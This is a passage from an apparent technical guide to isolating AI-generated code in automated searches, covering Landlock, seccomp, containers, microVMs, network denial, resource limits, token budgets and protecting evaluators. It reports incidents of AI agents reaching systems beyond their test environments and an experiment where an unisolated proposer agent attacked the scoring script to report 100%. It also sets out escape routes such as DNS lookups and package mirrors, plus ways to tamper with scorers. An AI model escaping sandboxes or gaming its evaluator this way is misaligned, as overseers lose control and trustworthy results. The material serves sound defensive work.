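| 1 | reading, writing, creating, removing and executing files |
| 4 | TCP, by port |
| 6 | signals, and local sockets without a file name |
| 9 | local sockets that have a file name |
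| 10 | UDP, by port |
| 12 | capabilities and new namespaces |

Landlock only recently added support for restricting UDP, which carries most name lookups. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandboxing tool built on Landlock and seccomp, and in May it still listed UDP as something Landlock could not restrict. Its tests ran on Linux 6.18, which has Landlock version 7. In the Linux kernel documentation, the network example on the 7.0 edition's *Landlock* page uses only TCP, while the 7.2 edition includes UDP. A designer should therefore query the running kernel for its Landlock version instead of relying on a description.

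Even the current version leaves gaps. The network rules filter by port, not by address, so a rule that permits port 443 permits connections to every server listening on that port. The rules also apply only to TCP and UDP. In older kernels, the TCP rules also mistakenly blocked some related protocols, such as SCTP and multipath TCP. A later fix stopped this, so a kernel update can let a worker use a protocol that was previously blocked. Multipath TCP matters most because it can also connect to ordinary TCP servers.

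Salaün advises programs to take a best-effort approach, using whatever restrictions the kernel supports and continuing without the rest. In his example, a program prints a warning and carries on if the kernel has no Landlock. This makes sense for a document viewer that wants to limit the damage from its own bugs, since refusing to start wouldn't help the user. With code that a language model wrote, the same approach would run the module without the protection the designer was counting on. Wang and Zheng's tool refuses to run if the kernel's Landlock version is below 6, and the `require` lines above do the same with a higher minimum. A designer with an older kernel can lower that minimum after deciding which other layer will provide the missing restrictions.

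Seccomp restricts the system calls a process can make. The launcher supplies a short program, called a filter, which the kernel runs before each call. The filter allows or blocks the call based on its number and arguments. Some arguments are pointers, which are addresses in the process's memory, and the filter cannot read what is stored there. Because calls pass paths by pointer, the filter can block all opening of files but can't permit one path and refuse another, which Landlock can do.

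Because a seccomp filter never follows pointers, it avoids a race between checking a path and using it. If a monitor reads a path from the program's memory, approves it and lets the call continue, another thread can change the path before it is used. But the same limitation means that seccomp has to be combined with other mechanisms, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox".

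The seccomp filter should be an allowlist for the same reasons as the source check. Linux keeps adding system calls. The io_uring calls, for example, let a program queue file and network operations in shared memory, where the filter doesn't check them individually. A denylist that names only older calls would miss those operations.

### Subprocesses, containers, gVisor and microVMs

Landlock and seccomp restrict a process that still uses the machine's own kernel. A designer can also put more software between the module and that kernel.

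A container is a group of processes with its own namespaces and usually its own directory tree, which comes from an image file. It has to run ordinary programs, so its default filter allows most system calls. *Tracekit Box (2026)*, which describes a system for running agents in small virtual machines, points out that all containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that one of them can exploit threatens all of them.

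gVisor adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It handles the system calls of the confined code itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the real kernel. Firecracker goes further and runs a microVM, a virtual machine with very few simulated devices. The confined code gets its own Linux kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware separates that kernel from the host.

| Boundary | What hostile code has to break | Start-up time |
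|---|---|---|
| Plain subprocess | nothing beyond the restrictions inside Python | the baseline |
| Subprocess with Landlock and seccomp | the host kernel, through the few permitted calls | about 5 ms over the baseline, measured |
| Container | the host kernel, through most of its calls, or the container software | about 60 ms for the low-level part and 260 ms for all of Docker, measured |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host kernel | about 200 ms, an estimate |
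| Firecracker microVM | usually the guest kernel, then the virtual machine software or hardware | about 100 ms to a few hundred ms, second-hand figures |

The figures come from different machines, so only large differences are informative. Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on a laptop-class processor. Their tool took about 6 milliseconds in total and Docker took about 44 times as long, which implies roughly 260 milliseconds. One of them works for the company that develops their tool. Their comparison table also lists 200 milliseconds for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker, but they did not measure either. *Tracekit Box* cites Firecracker boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds from an earlier paper.

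The *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) timed runc, the program that Docker and similar tools use to create containers. Runc took 59 milliseconds on a machine with a heavy processor load and, oddly, about 6 milliseconds longer in the baseline. Docker therefore probably spends most of its start-up time on work outside runc, such as preparing the image.

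For programs with many dependencies, startup time depends less on the choice of boundary than on the packages. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, started a container whose image was not yet on the machine and imported three large Python packages. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 to download and unpack one layer of the image. With an image already in place, importing one of the packages took 1.0 to 7.3 seconds, depending on the package and whether Python had already compiled it. Restoring a snapshot of a process that had already imported the package cut this to 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. By their measurements, restoring even a nearly empty snapshot would take about 0.32 seconds, so this method would not help the running example, which imports only `math`.

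Start-up time is a weak reason to avoid a strong boundary for steering modules. Suppose a search tries 500 modules, each module directs only five model calls, and each call takes two seconds. Run one after another, the calls take 5,000 seconds. Starting a Docker container for each module adds about 130 seconds, or 2.6%, while the process sandbox adds about 3 seconds. Start-up time matters more for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, which is the use Wang and Zheng designed their tool for.

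The decision can therefore depend on who might attack. On a dedicated machine, a process with all nine steps applied is a reasonable boundary for modules that are only buggy or that a search has selected for high scores. If outside text can reach the proposer, or if the machine holds other people's data, a microVM is worth the extra work, with the same steps repeated inside it. Wang and Zheng, who have good reason to favor process sandboxes, also recommend microVMs when several customers share a machine and some may be hostile.

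The word "sandbox" can refer to different isolation boundaries. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Gemini CLI can use Docker, gVisor or two other tools on Linux, that Claude Code's operating-system sandbox is optional, and that Hermes has no such isolation when it runs locally. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent framework whose "sandboxed code executor" can be a subprocess, a Docker container or a Firecracker microVM. One configuration setting in that framework determines whether code runs with the isolation in the first row of the table or the last.

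### Four ways to deny the network

Import bans, such as those in the source check and the reduced built-ins, are the weakest of the four methods because the module can bypass them by exploiting a flaw in the checker or reaching a networking function through another object.

A seccomp filter that refuses to create sockets is much stronger. The kernel applies it to all code in the process, including libraries written in C, and it covers SCTP and multipath TCP as well as the protocols that Landlock controls. It works only if the worker holds no connection opened earlier and the filter has no exceptions. An exception may be needed when the worker uses a socket to talk to its controller. *Airlock* (2026) runs agents in a Docker container inside a virtual machine, and its filter has to permit vsock, a kind of socket that connects a virtual machine to programs outside it. A trusted program in the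 container uses that socket and then starts the agent under a second filter that intercepts the agent's own socket calls. The running example needs no exception because it creates its pipes before installing the filter.

The launcher can also start the worker in a new network namespace, which contains only a loopback interface. Through it, a process can reach only itself and other processes in the same namespace. A connection to any other address fails because the kernel has no route to it. This holds for every internet protocol and doesn't depend on a list of system calls, so it still works if the seccomp filter has a mistake. *AgentForge* (2026), a system of agents for software development, runs generated code this way, in a Docker container with networking disabled, and deletes the container after each run. If the worker runs in a microVM, the launcher can leave out the virtual network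 card instead.

Many agents can't work without a network, since they install packages or call outside services. Their designers have to filter outbound traffic, so that some connections succeed and the rest fail. Wang and Zheng's tool shows how much such a filter has to get right:

- It must turn permitted names into addresses. The tool looks up each name once at the start and keeps the result, and it does not accept patterns such as "any subdomain of this site".
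- It must check the address that the connection really uses. The tool's supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox, copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, because another thread could otherwise change the address after the check.
- It must tell apart services that share an address. An address and port that lead to a legitimate service can also lead to one that an attacker controls, so the tool can check the site and path of each web request.
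- It must read encrypted requests to do so. For that, the confined program has to trust a special certificate, and without it the tool can check only the address and port.

The filter adds little delay. In Wang and Zheng's test, a short message and its reply took 55 microseconds with the filter and 20 without, a difference nobody would notice in a model call. The filter's main drawback is the amount of code that has to be correct. It must handle every possible destination correctly, and an error in any of the parts listed above can let traffic out. Leaving out the network interface depends only on the interface being absent, which a test can check by listing the worker's interfaces.

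A steering module never needs the network, so its designer can use the first three methods together and leave out the fourth.

### Other routes out

A program can send data by looking up a domain name. The computer passes the name to a resolver, which may forward the query to a server that the domain's owner runs, and both the name and the answer can contain data. Salaün's example of Landlock network rules permits these lookups by opening port 53 for TCP and UDP. That suits a program that needs them, but it would give a steering module a slow two-way connection. Because the rules specify only ports, the module could also reach any other server that listens on port 53.

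Designers often let a sandbox reach a package mirror, a local server that supplies copies of public software. If the mirror lacks a package, it may forward the request to the public server, including whatever package name the sandboxed code chose. Packages can also run code during installation. Steering modules don't need a mirror, because the designer can put any permitted library into the read-only mount beforehand.

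Local sockets connect programs on the same machine. Some appear as files, so a process without a network interface can still use them if it can see the file. Databases and password agents often listen on such sockets. The control socket of a container service is the most dangerous, because anyone who can send it commands can usually take over the machine. Leaving these files out of the mounts keeps the process from reaching the sockets. Landlock version 9 and later can also block access to them, and the filter on socket creation does too.

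In a microVM, vsock plays a similar role because it works without a network card. *Tracekit Box* uses it so that the host can offer the virtual machine only a few chosen channels. Each program that answers on one of these channels becomes part of the sandbox boundary.

Under all of these arrangements, the worker can still reach the network indirectly through the controller, which has network access and credentials and acts on what the worker sends. Wang and Zheng make the same point about sandboxes joined by pipes. The kernel can deny the first sandbox network access, but code in it can still shape the bytes that the next one receives. In the running example, the worker sends only a name and an integer, but any prompt text that a module wrote would leave the machine with every model call. The worker's error log is also a risk, because a person or another program may later open it on a machine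 with full network access.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Several incidents in 2026 showed that experienced operators can be wrong about what a test environment can reach. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face in July. Later that month, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic said its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In September, Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had bypassed internet access restrictions during a training run.

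These were general agents with tools, and they had far more ways to act than a restricted steering module whose function returns a name and a number. The incidents therefore don't show how often such a function would escape. They are better evidence that people who run test environments make mistakes. Both companies employ security specialists and had good reason to be careful, yet their agents still reached systems that should have been out of bounds. A designer with a simpler system can make the same kind of mistake, for example by omitting a launch option and so starting the worker with the host's network. Trying to make a connection from the worker will reveal this, even if reading the configuration does not.

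### Testing the deployed boundary

The tests should use the same machine, kernel, launcher, user account and mounts as the search. They need a probe, a harmless program that takes the module's place and attempts each forbidden action. The probe has to skip the source check, which would otherwise reject it and leave the kernel's restrictions untested. A separate test driver should run the probe using the same set-up functions as the real driver, so that the real driver needs no switch for turning off the source check.

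For the running example, the probe should try to:

- read a file in the controller's directory, and get the size of one whose path it knows;
- write a file anywhere;
- connect to a test server by TCP, UDP and multipath TCP, over both versions of the internet protocol;
- look up a name;
- open a local socket that exists on the host;
- start a process or a thread, and send the controller a signal;
- find an environment variable or an open descriptor that is not on the expected list.

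Each attempt must fail because the sandbox blocked it. A connection can also fail because the test server is down, so the test should first make the same connection from outside the sandbox and then confirm that the server received nothing from inside. The type of error shows which layer blocked the attempt. A missing route points to the network namespace, while a refusal to create the socket points to seccomp. The designer can test each layer separately by switching off the other and checking that the connection still fails.

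Permitted actions also need tests, because a worker that can't do anything would pass every test of forbidden ones. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks and paired most of the denials with a similar action that had to succeed. For example, they paired a forbidden read outside the permitted directory with an allowed read inside it. All ten checks gave the expected result, which confirms that the tool enforces its rules in ordinary cases on one machine, but the checks did not include attempts to attack the tool. In the running example, the matching test is to confirm that the real module still returns B and 5 when given the original data for candidates A and B.

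The full set of tests takes seconds, so it can run at the start of each search and again after any update to the kernel, the container software or Python. Without such a test, most designers would not notice an update like the fix that exempted multipath TCP from Landlock's rules. During the search, the kernel can also log the accesses that Landlock denies. Salaün suggests that interpreters that run unknown scripts may turn this logging off to avoid clutter, but a steering worker should leave it on because even one denial is worth investigating.

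If any set-up step or test fails, the run must stop. The controller uses its default choice when a module crashes, but it should not do so here. If it did, the search would continue under the default rule while its records suggested that the module was in charge, and nobody would learn that the sandbox was broken. Retrying is acceptable if the cause may be temporary, as long as each attempt applies every restriction. Above all, the launcher must never fall back to a weaker boundary, such as a plain subprocess when Docker is unavailable, because the search would appear to work normally and its results would not show that the protection was missing.

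## Limiting processor time, memory, elapsed time and model calls

A worker without file or network access can still keep a processor busy, fill the machine's memory or leave the controller waiting forever for a reply. Security engineers call this denial of service, and an ordinary bug can cause it as easily as an attack. The module in the running example needs microseconds of computation and little memory beyond the interpreter's own, so its limits can be tight. Suppose the controller allows one second of elapsed time per decision, two seconds of processor time per worker, 512 MB of memory and no further processes. Enforcing these limits takes several mechanisms because each measures something different.

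### Limits for one process and for a group

On Linux, a process can limit itself with the system call `setrlimit`. The driver could do this just before it installs the seccomp filter:

```python
import resource

MB = 1024 * 1024
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_CPU, (2, 3))
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_AS, (512 * MB, 512 * MB))
resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_FSIZE, (0, 0))
```

These lines cap processor time in seconds, address space in bytes and the size of any file the process writes. Each pair contains a soft limit and a hard limit. According to Arch Linux's copy of the manual, the kernel enforces the soft limit. An unprivileged process can raise its soft limit up to the hard limit, but it cannot raise the hard limit again after lowering it. The two memory values are equal so that the module cannot raise its memory limit. After two seconds of processor time, the kernel sends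 a signal that normally ends the process, and after three seconds it kills the process whatever the program does. A launcher can set the same limits from outside with `prlimit`, which takes a process number and is covered in the Linux manual page *getrlimit(2)*.

Child processes inherit these limits, but the kernel starts each child's count at zero. A worker with a 10-second limit and 64 children can therefore use 650 processor-seconds, 10 for each process. If each child can use 512 MB of memory, the 64 children can take 32 GB. Capping the number of processes does not limit total processor time, because the cap applies only to processes that exist at the same moment, and the worker can start another child when one has used up its 10 seconds.

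CS50's *getrlimit, setrlimit, prlimit* explains that the kernel counts all processes with the same real user ID toward the `setrlimit` process cap and exempts privileged processes. Two workers under one account therefore share the cap, and one can use up the allowance for both. If a faulty launcher starts a worker as administrator, the cap does not apply to it.

Linux control groups (currently cgroup v2) count the resource use of a whole group of processes together. Child processes start in their parent's group, and the worker can't leave its group without write access to the files that control membership.

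| Limit | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `RLIMIT_CPU` | processor-seconds of one process | child processes, time spent waiting |
| `RLIMIT_AS` | address space of one process | child processes |
| `RLIMIT_NPROC` | processes of one user account at one moment | replacements for processes that have ended |
| `RLIMIT_FSIZE` | size of each file | number of files |
| `cpu.max` (cgroup) | a group's share of the processors | total use over time |
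| `memory.max` (cgroup) | memory that a group is using | swap space, which has its own setting |
| `pids.max` (cgroup) | processes and threads in a group at one moment | replacements for those that have ended |
| Controller's deadline | elapsed time | heavy use before the deadline |

For the running example, `pids.max` can be 1. The seccomp filter already blocks new processes, so this setting matters only if the filter has a mistake.

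### Rate limits and total limits

The cgroup setting `cpu.max` limits how much processor time a group can use in each period. With the values 50,000 and 100,000, the group may use 50 milliseconds in every 100, which is half of one processor. This keeps the rest of the machine responsive, but a worker that runs all day can still use 43,200 processor-seconds. To cap the total, `RLIMIT_CPU` ends a process after it has used a fixed amount of processor time, however long that takes.

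cgroup v2 has no setting for a group's total processor time. It does keep a running count, which includes processes that have already ended, so the controller can read the count at intervals and kill the group when it gets too high. A rate limit combined with a deadline also bounds the total. If the group may use q processors for T seconds, its total use is at most q × T processor-seconds. Half a processor for 60 seconds gives 30, while the same deadline on a machine with eight free processors and no rate limit gives 480.

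A rate limit can make legitimate code miss its deadline. Suppose a decision needs 60 milliseconds of computation under the half-processor setting. The code runs for 50 milliseconds, waits 50 for the next period to begin, and then runs for the last 10. The decision takes 110 milliseconds and would exceed an elapsed-time limit of 100.

### Memory, and how fast one expression can use it

`RLIMIT_AS` limits the address space a process reserves, including memory it never uses. Numerical libraries and threads often reserve large areas in advance, so a program that uses 200 MB may fail under a 512 MB limit. The module in the running example loads no numerical libraries, so it reserves only a little more memory than it uses.

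When a process reaches its address-space limit, requests for more memory return an error, as manpath.be's *getrlimit(2)* explains, and Python usually turns that error into a `MemoryError` that the driver can report. When a group exceeds `memory.max`, the kernel first tries to reclaim memory and kills a process if that fails, so the controller has to check the group's event counts to learn why the worker died. Using both limits makes sense, with the address-space limit slightly lower, so that a single oversized request produces a readable error and the group limit covers everything else.

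`setrlimit` also has an option to limit resident memory, the part of a process's memory that is in physical RAM. CS50 notes that this option works only in some versions of Linux 2.4, which are more than twenty years old. Capping resident memory therefore requires a cgroup, or a monitor that checks the process's memory use at intervals and can miss a sudden jump.

Such jumps are easy to produce in Python, where multiplying a tuple repeats its elements. A one-element tuple times ten billion needs 80 GB. The source check for the running example accepts that expression because it contains only a tuple, constants and a multiplication. A memory limit stops it at once, whereas a time limit might not stop it until the machine is already short of memory.

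Huge integers usually cause a time problem before a memory problem. Each squaring doubles the number of digits, so the next squaring takes roughly three times as long with the multiplication method Python uses for large numbers. If one squaring takes a second, the tenth after it takes about 59,000 seconds, or more than 16 hours, but needs about a thousand times as much memory.

Matching a regular expression can take a lot of time while using hardly any memory. With some patterns, each extra character in the text doubles the number of combinations to try, so 30 more characters multiply the work by about a billion. The steering module has no access to regular expressions, but it can still hang the controller if the controller searches text from the worker with such a pattern. The worker's limits don't apply to the controller. The controller should cap the length of that text first, then process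 it with simple string operations.

### The controller's deadline

A worker that sleeps or waits uses no processor time, so `RLIMIT_CPU` may never stop it. Stopping it requires a limit on elapsed time. The controller has to measure that time itself, because the module shares a process with the driver and could change the function that reads the clock or any duration the driver reports. The controller should read a monotonic clock, which doesn't jump when the system corrects the date, just before it sends the search state and again when the complete reply has arrived. It should get processor time from the kernel's counts.

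Some programs set the deadline inside the worker instead. They ask the kernel to send a signal after a set time and register a Python function that raises an exception when the signal arrives. Python runs that function only between bytecode instructions, so during a long call into C code, the function can't run until the call returns. Some C functions check for pending signals, but a designer can't rely on every library to do so. The exception is also raised inside the module's code, where a `try` statement could catch it. An internal alarm is convenient for getting an error message from ordinary slow code, provided the controller can still kill the process from outside.

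The deadline has to cover every read and write on the pipes. A worker could announce a 30-byte reply, send 20 bytes and stop, and a controller with no read deadline would wait forever for the rest. The controller's writes can also block, because a pipe holds a limited amount of data and the worker may never read it.

If the module may call a model through the proxy, waiting for the provider would soon use up its one-second limit. The controller can pause the decision clock until it sends the answer. A longer limit on the whole decision, perhaps two minutes including the wait, then restricts how long a slow provider can delay it.

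Killing the worker does not necessarily kill its children. On Linux, a child whose parent dies gets a new parent and keeps running. It may also hold the output pipe open, which leaves the controller waiting for the output to end. Sending the signal to the whole process group reaches most children, but a process can move itself into a new group. Writing to a cgroup's `cgroup.kill` file kills every process in the cgroup, including any that have changed process group. The kernel also kills every process in a PID namespace when the namespace's first process dies. After a kill, the controller should check that the cgroup or namespace is empty before it starts another worker.

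### Output and disk space

The length prefix already lets the controller refuse an oversized reply, and 1 KiB is a sensible maximum. The error log has no such prefix, so the controller should stop reading it after a fixed size, such as 64 KiB. If it read the whole log before checking the length, the worker could fill the controller's memory. Even a reply within the 1 KiB limit can contain a thousand opening brackets, which may make the JSON reader raise an unusual error, so the controller must treat any exception during parsing as an invalid reply.

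The running example has no writable directory, so it can't fill a disk. Its error log has to be a pipe because the file-size limit above is zero. A module that needed scratch files would also need a cap on the directory's total size, because a limit of 10 MB per file still permits 10,000 files totaling 100 GB. A small in-memory directory works well, since it has a fixed size and counts toward `memory.max`. Mukherjee and Tanjim run their generated scaffolds in `/tmp`, which many programs normally share, and their list of sandbox settings has no disk limit.

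### Budgets for model calls and tokens

Model calls cost money, so their total number needs a limit. Tokens, the pieces of text by which providers charge, need a separate limit because one call with a long prompt can cost more than fifty short ones. Mukherjee and Tanjim therefore cap both, and a scaffold that used all its calls could use only 500 tokens per call on average.

The controller can count the tokens in a prompt before sending it, but not those in the answer. It should therefore reserve the most tokens the request could use and release the unused part afterwards. For a 3,000-token prompt and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens, it reserves 7,000. If the answer has 1,500 tokens, it releases 2,500. Without reservations, five such requests running in parallel could each be approved against the same 10,000 remaining tokens and together use 35,000.

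Mukherjee and Tanjim also penalize token use in the reward that guides their search, where saving 1,000 tokens counts as much as gaining one percentage point of accuracy. This favors scaffolds that use fewer tokens but does not limit how many a scaffold can use, since one that gains 20 points can use 15,000 extra tokens and still earn a higher reward. The penalty can therefore supplement a hard cap but not replace it.

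*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* separates advice about output length from enforcement when it asks models to write code. Its Claude models receive a countdown from 96,000 tokens that is not enforced. The enforced limit is 128,000 output tokens, and the Claude models are not told about it. Only one of the 12,185 requests in the main study reached that limit. A limit that is rarely reached loses few results and still bounds the damage from a runaway answer.

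A budget's unit should be chosen as carefully as its size. *SPEAR* counts its own agent's evaluations in full passes over a dataset, but counts those of the rival method GEPA in single rows. It reports that its agent settles on a prompt after two or three full evaluations, against about 500 evaluations for GEPA. With 130 rows, three full evaluations cover 390 rows, not far below 500. On one task with 130 rows, *SPEAR*'s agent used more input tokens than GEPA (about 16.2 million against 12.9 million) but about half as many output tokens.

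*SPEAR*'s analysis code can also call a model through a helper function. The system's formal budget counts full evaluations, so those calls would need a separate limit or a shared one, like the 16-call limit in *Evolution Under Fire*.

### Published limits and what they add up to

| System | What the limits cover | Time | Memory | Model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and Tanjim | a generated scaffold | 30 s per call, 300 s elapsed | none listed | 200 calls, 100,000 tokens |
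| *SPEAR* | one run of the agent's analysis code | 60 s elapsed | 512 MB resident | 20 full evaluations per search by default |
| *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, networks | code that builds one network | 120 s elapsed and 120 s of processor time | none listed | not applicable |
| *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, players | a program that plays one episode of a game | 10 s per step, 600 s of processor time per episode | none listed | not applicable |
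| *ExecuGraph* | one process that runs generated code | 5 s elapsed by default | none listed | not applicable |

The numbers can't be ranked by strictness, because they cover different things. *SPEAR*'s 60 seconds apply to one run of analysis code, and its agent may take 100 steps by default. If every step ran code for the full time, the total would be 6,000 seconds. *SPEAR* also has the only memory cap in the table. It calls its process isolation "advisory", so the cap, like the rest of that sandbox, protects against mistakes but not attacks. *ExecuGraph* kept memory from affecting its results by choosing test problems with inputs of at most 1 MB. Its experiments ran on Windows, which has no `setrlimit`, so a memory cap there would need a different mechanism.

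Game players have a 10-second limit on each step and a 600-second limit on processor time. An episode allows 3L + 10 actions, where L is the length of a known solution. If L is 20, the player has 70 actions, which could take 700 seconds at 10 seconds each. A player that computes the whole time would reach the processor limit after 60 actions. The step limit is still needed to stop a player that waits without computing, because waiting uses almost no processor time.

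Designers should multiply limits together before a search starts to find its maximum running time. Mukherjee and Tanjim evaluate about 100 candidate scaffolds in each of their main domains, on 50 examples each. If a candidate may take 30 seconds per example, the search in one domain may take 100 × 50 × 30 = 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours. If their 300-second limit applies to a candidate's whole evaluation, the maximum falls to 30,000 seconds, a little over 8 hours. If it applies to each example, and the 30-second limit to each model call within that example, the maximum rises to 1.5 million seconds, or more than 17 days.

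The token cap has the same range, depending on whether it applies to a whole evaluation or to each example. A cap on the whole evaluation allows an average of 2,000 tokens per example. That is enough for the paper's selected scaffolds, which average 672, but scaffolds from the comparison system DSPy average 2,229 and would run out before the evaluation ended. A cap on each example allows 500 million tokens over the search.

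The remedy is to set a time limit for the whole search and cap each inner limit at the time remaining. If the search has 20 seconds left, a call that normally gets 30 seconds should get 20. The agent framework of Srivastava and colleagues propagates timeouts this way and also has a daily budget cap on its server. The total time is easier to calculate for steering modules. Five hundred modules that each make one decision of at most one second can use little more than eight minutes, excluding start-up and model calls.

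### Scoring a timeout

The search must still score a module that times out, and how it does so affects which modules it keeps. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* treats a timeout as an invalid action that uses up one of the player's steps. If the known solution takes 10 actions, the player has 40 steps, so after five timeouts it has 35 left and can still win. *SPEAR* sets a time limit for each row of an evaluation so that one slow row doesn't block the rest, and it counts a timed-out row as a wrong answer.

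Neither rule is fair when the delay comes from the provider. In some of *SPEAR*'s evaluations, between 5% and 30% of the rows hit the provider's rate limit, and retrying after 1.5 seconds did not help. Counting 30% of the rows as wrong would have lowered the score of a prompt with a true accuracy of 90% to 63%. *SPEAR* instead retries the failed rows afterwards, one per second, pausing 30 seconds between passes.

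*ExecuGraph* records timeouts separately from wrong answers, crashes and sandbox violations. On its 30-problem test suite, none of the failures in the three main conditions was a timeout, so a longer time limit would not have changed those results. Recording only passes and failures would not have shown this.

In the running example, the controller uses its default choice when the module times out, so a good final score may be due to the default rule rather than the module. If a search makes 20 decisions and the module times out on 8, the default rule has made 40% of the decisions. The controller should record each default beside the module's own choices and reject a module that times out more than a few times. Without a penalty for timeouts, a module that never returned a choice would score as well as the default rule, and the proposer might build on it.

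The module has no access to random numbers, the clock or earlier state, so the same input leads to the same calculation. The controller can therefore check a timed-out decision by rerunning it once in a fresh worker on an idle processor. If the second run finishes well within the limit, the machine probably caused the timeout, and if it also times out, the module did.

### Limits on a busy machine

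Elapsed time depends on what else the machine is doing. If eight workers compete for four processors, each gets about half of one, and a decision that needs 60 milliseconds of processor time takes about 120. The module would meet a 100-millisecond limit when run alone but exceed it when run beside seven others. A search could then prefer one module to another because of when each ran.

*ExecuGraph* shows that elapsed time can be only loosely related to the amount of work. Its simplest condition averaged 16.6 seconds per problem with one model call and 389 tokens. A version that could retry averaged only 13.3 seconds, despite using more calls (1.5) and more tokens (507). The full system averaged 113 seconds in one comparison and 45 in another, with almost the same number of tokens. These times come from a laptop that also ran the models, so most of the variation probably has nothing to do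 with the generated code.

It helps to enforce a looser time limit than the one stated. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* tells models that a network must be ready within 60 seconds but allows 120. For one restricted kind of game player, it states a limit of 50 milliseconds per step but allows 100. Code that respects the stated limit therefore still passes on a machine that is temporarily half as fast. The system also restricts numerical libraries to one thread, so a program's speed depends less on how many processors are free.

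The controller can reduce the variation further by running no more workers than there are processors and by using processor time as the main limit, with a generous elapsed-time deadline to stop workers that wait without computing. Processor time varies too, because programs compete for the processor's cache, but usually much less than elapsed time. If the evaluator times candidate programs, it should have its own processors, and the controller should pause or end the worker between decisions. Otherwise, a module that kept computing could slow down a candidate and lower its score.

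A limit on the number of operations gives the same result on any computer, whatever else is running. In one condition of the same study, models write game players in a restricted form of NumPy, in which loops run at most 256 times and cannot be nested. A special runtime counts the operations and the array elements they process, and it rejects players that exceed a cap. An interpreter that walks the syntax tree could count a steering module's steps in the same way. But a single step can involve a lot of work, such as multiplying two huge integers, so the interpreter also has to limit the size of values, and the worker still needs a deadline and a memory limit as backups.

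## Keeping the evaluator and its data out of reach

Even if the steering module stays within every limit on time, memory and model calls, generated code can still ruin a search by changing how the controller measures results. The circle-packing system runs two kinds of generated code, the steering module and the candidate programs. The steering module needs only the trial counts and mean scores in its input, so its worker doesn't need the evaluator's files. The candidate programs are harder to separate from the evaluator because it has to score the packing each one produces. They need their own workers, with the same confinement and a longer time limit.

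### What needs protection

The scoring code is the obvious target, but a score depends on several other things.

| Part | In the circle-packing system | What generated code could do with access |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring code | the overlap check and the sum of the radii | get an invalid packing accepted |
| Tests and answers | none that are secret | return known answers without solving anything |
| Libraries the scorer imports | `json` and `math` | change a score while the scoring code stays the same |
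| Stored scores | each candidate's trial count and mean | make a weak candidate look strong |
| Selection rule | the highest valid score wins | pick a different winner from honest scores |
| Log | every candidate, request and score | hide failed attempts or changes |

Most parts of the evaluator and its data need protection only against changes. In a packing problem, for example, the rules are public, so a candidate program gains nothing by reading the code that checks for overlaps. Tests and answers must also be unreadable, because a program that can read the answers can return them even if it can't compute them.

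The steering module should have no say in which candidate wins at the end. The controller applies that rule to its own records.

### Why a read-only scoring file is not enough

Suppose a read-only scoring script imports the candidate program as a Python module, calls it and checks the packing it returns. Both programs then run in the same process. File permissions protect the script on disk, but the candidate can replace functions and change variables in the copy in memory, and read any answers the scorer has loaded. Checking the file's digest would not detect this, because the file on disk stays the same.

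Separate processes give the scorer little protection if it shares a writable directory with generated code. On Linux, a directory's permissions normally control who can delete or rename the files in it, so a program that can write to the directory can usually swap a read-only file for another with the same name. Python also searches the script's own directory for most imports before the standard library, so a file there can replace a library module of the same name. The scorer should therefore be in a directory that generated code can't write to, and it should start in Python's isolated mode, which leaves the script's directory and the user's own packages off the search path.

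Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, tested what happens without such protection. Their system evolves scaffolds for agents that write secure code. For the test, they removed the container that isolates each evaluation and stopped restoring the scoring files after each change. The agent immediately targeted the scoring script, and the run's reported score was 100% on every measure.

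In its normal set-up, the system saves the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests before each edit by the proposer and restores them afterwards, so any changes the proposer makes to them are undone before evaluation. Each evaluation runs in a container without network access, and the container image includes neither the reference solutions nor the held-out tasks.

The scaffolds in that system also contain their own tests, which the proposer may edit. The easiest way to get past a failing test is to delete it, so a check on the syntax tree requires the new version to keep every named assertion from the parent's tests. Editable tests help catch broken code early, but the score has to come from tests that the proposer can't edit.

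### Scoring one candidate

The controller can score a candidate program in six steps:

1. Copy the program into a new directory, make the copy read-only and compute its digest.
2. Start a fresh worker that can see this copy and the task's inputs, but no answers, scoring code or earlier scores.
3. Read the program's output from a pipe, up to a fixed size.
4. End the worker and confirm that none of its processes remain.
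5. Start a separate scoring process, which parses the output as data and computes the score.
6. Record the score beside the digests and apply the selection rule.

Freezing the program before it runs ensures that the archived version is the one that ran. Otherwise, the program could rewrite its own file during the run. The controller must compute the digest itself, because a worker could report a false one. The controller should also record digests of the scoring code, its libraries, the test data and the Python installation, since a change to any of these could change the score.

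The worker has to end before the scorer starts, because a leftover process might read the answers once the scorer loads them. The scorer runs outside the controller because it handles untrusted data and may have bugs. It holds the answers but no credentials, and it can't write to the score records. It returns one number, which the controller stores.

For the circle-packing problem, the candidate outputs a JSON list of 26 circles, each with two coordinates and a radius. After parsing it, the scorer could use this function:

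```python
def score(circles):
    if type(circles) is not list or len(circles) != 26:
        return None
    for c in circles:
        if type(c) is not list or len(c) != 3:
            return None
        if any(type(v) is not float or not math.isfinite(v) for v in c):
            return None
    for i, (x, y, r) in enumerate(circles):
        if r <= 0 or min(x, y, 1 - x, 1 - y) < r:
            return None
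        for u, v, s in circles[:i]:
            if math.hypot(x - u, y - v) < r + s:
                return None
    return sum(r for x, y, r in circles) / BEST_KNOWN
```

The function never calls anything the candidate supplied. It checks that every value is finite because NaN would otherwise pass all the later tests.

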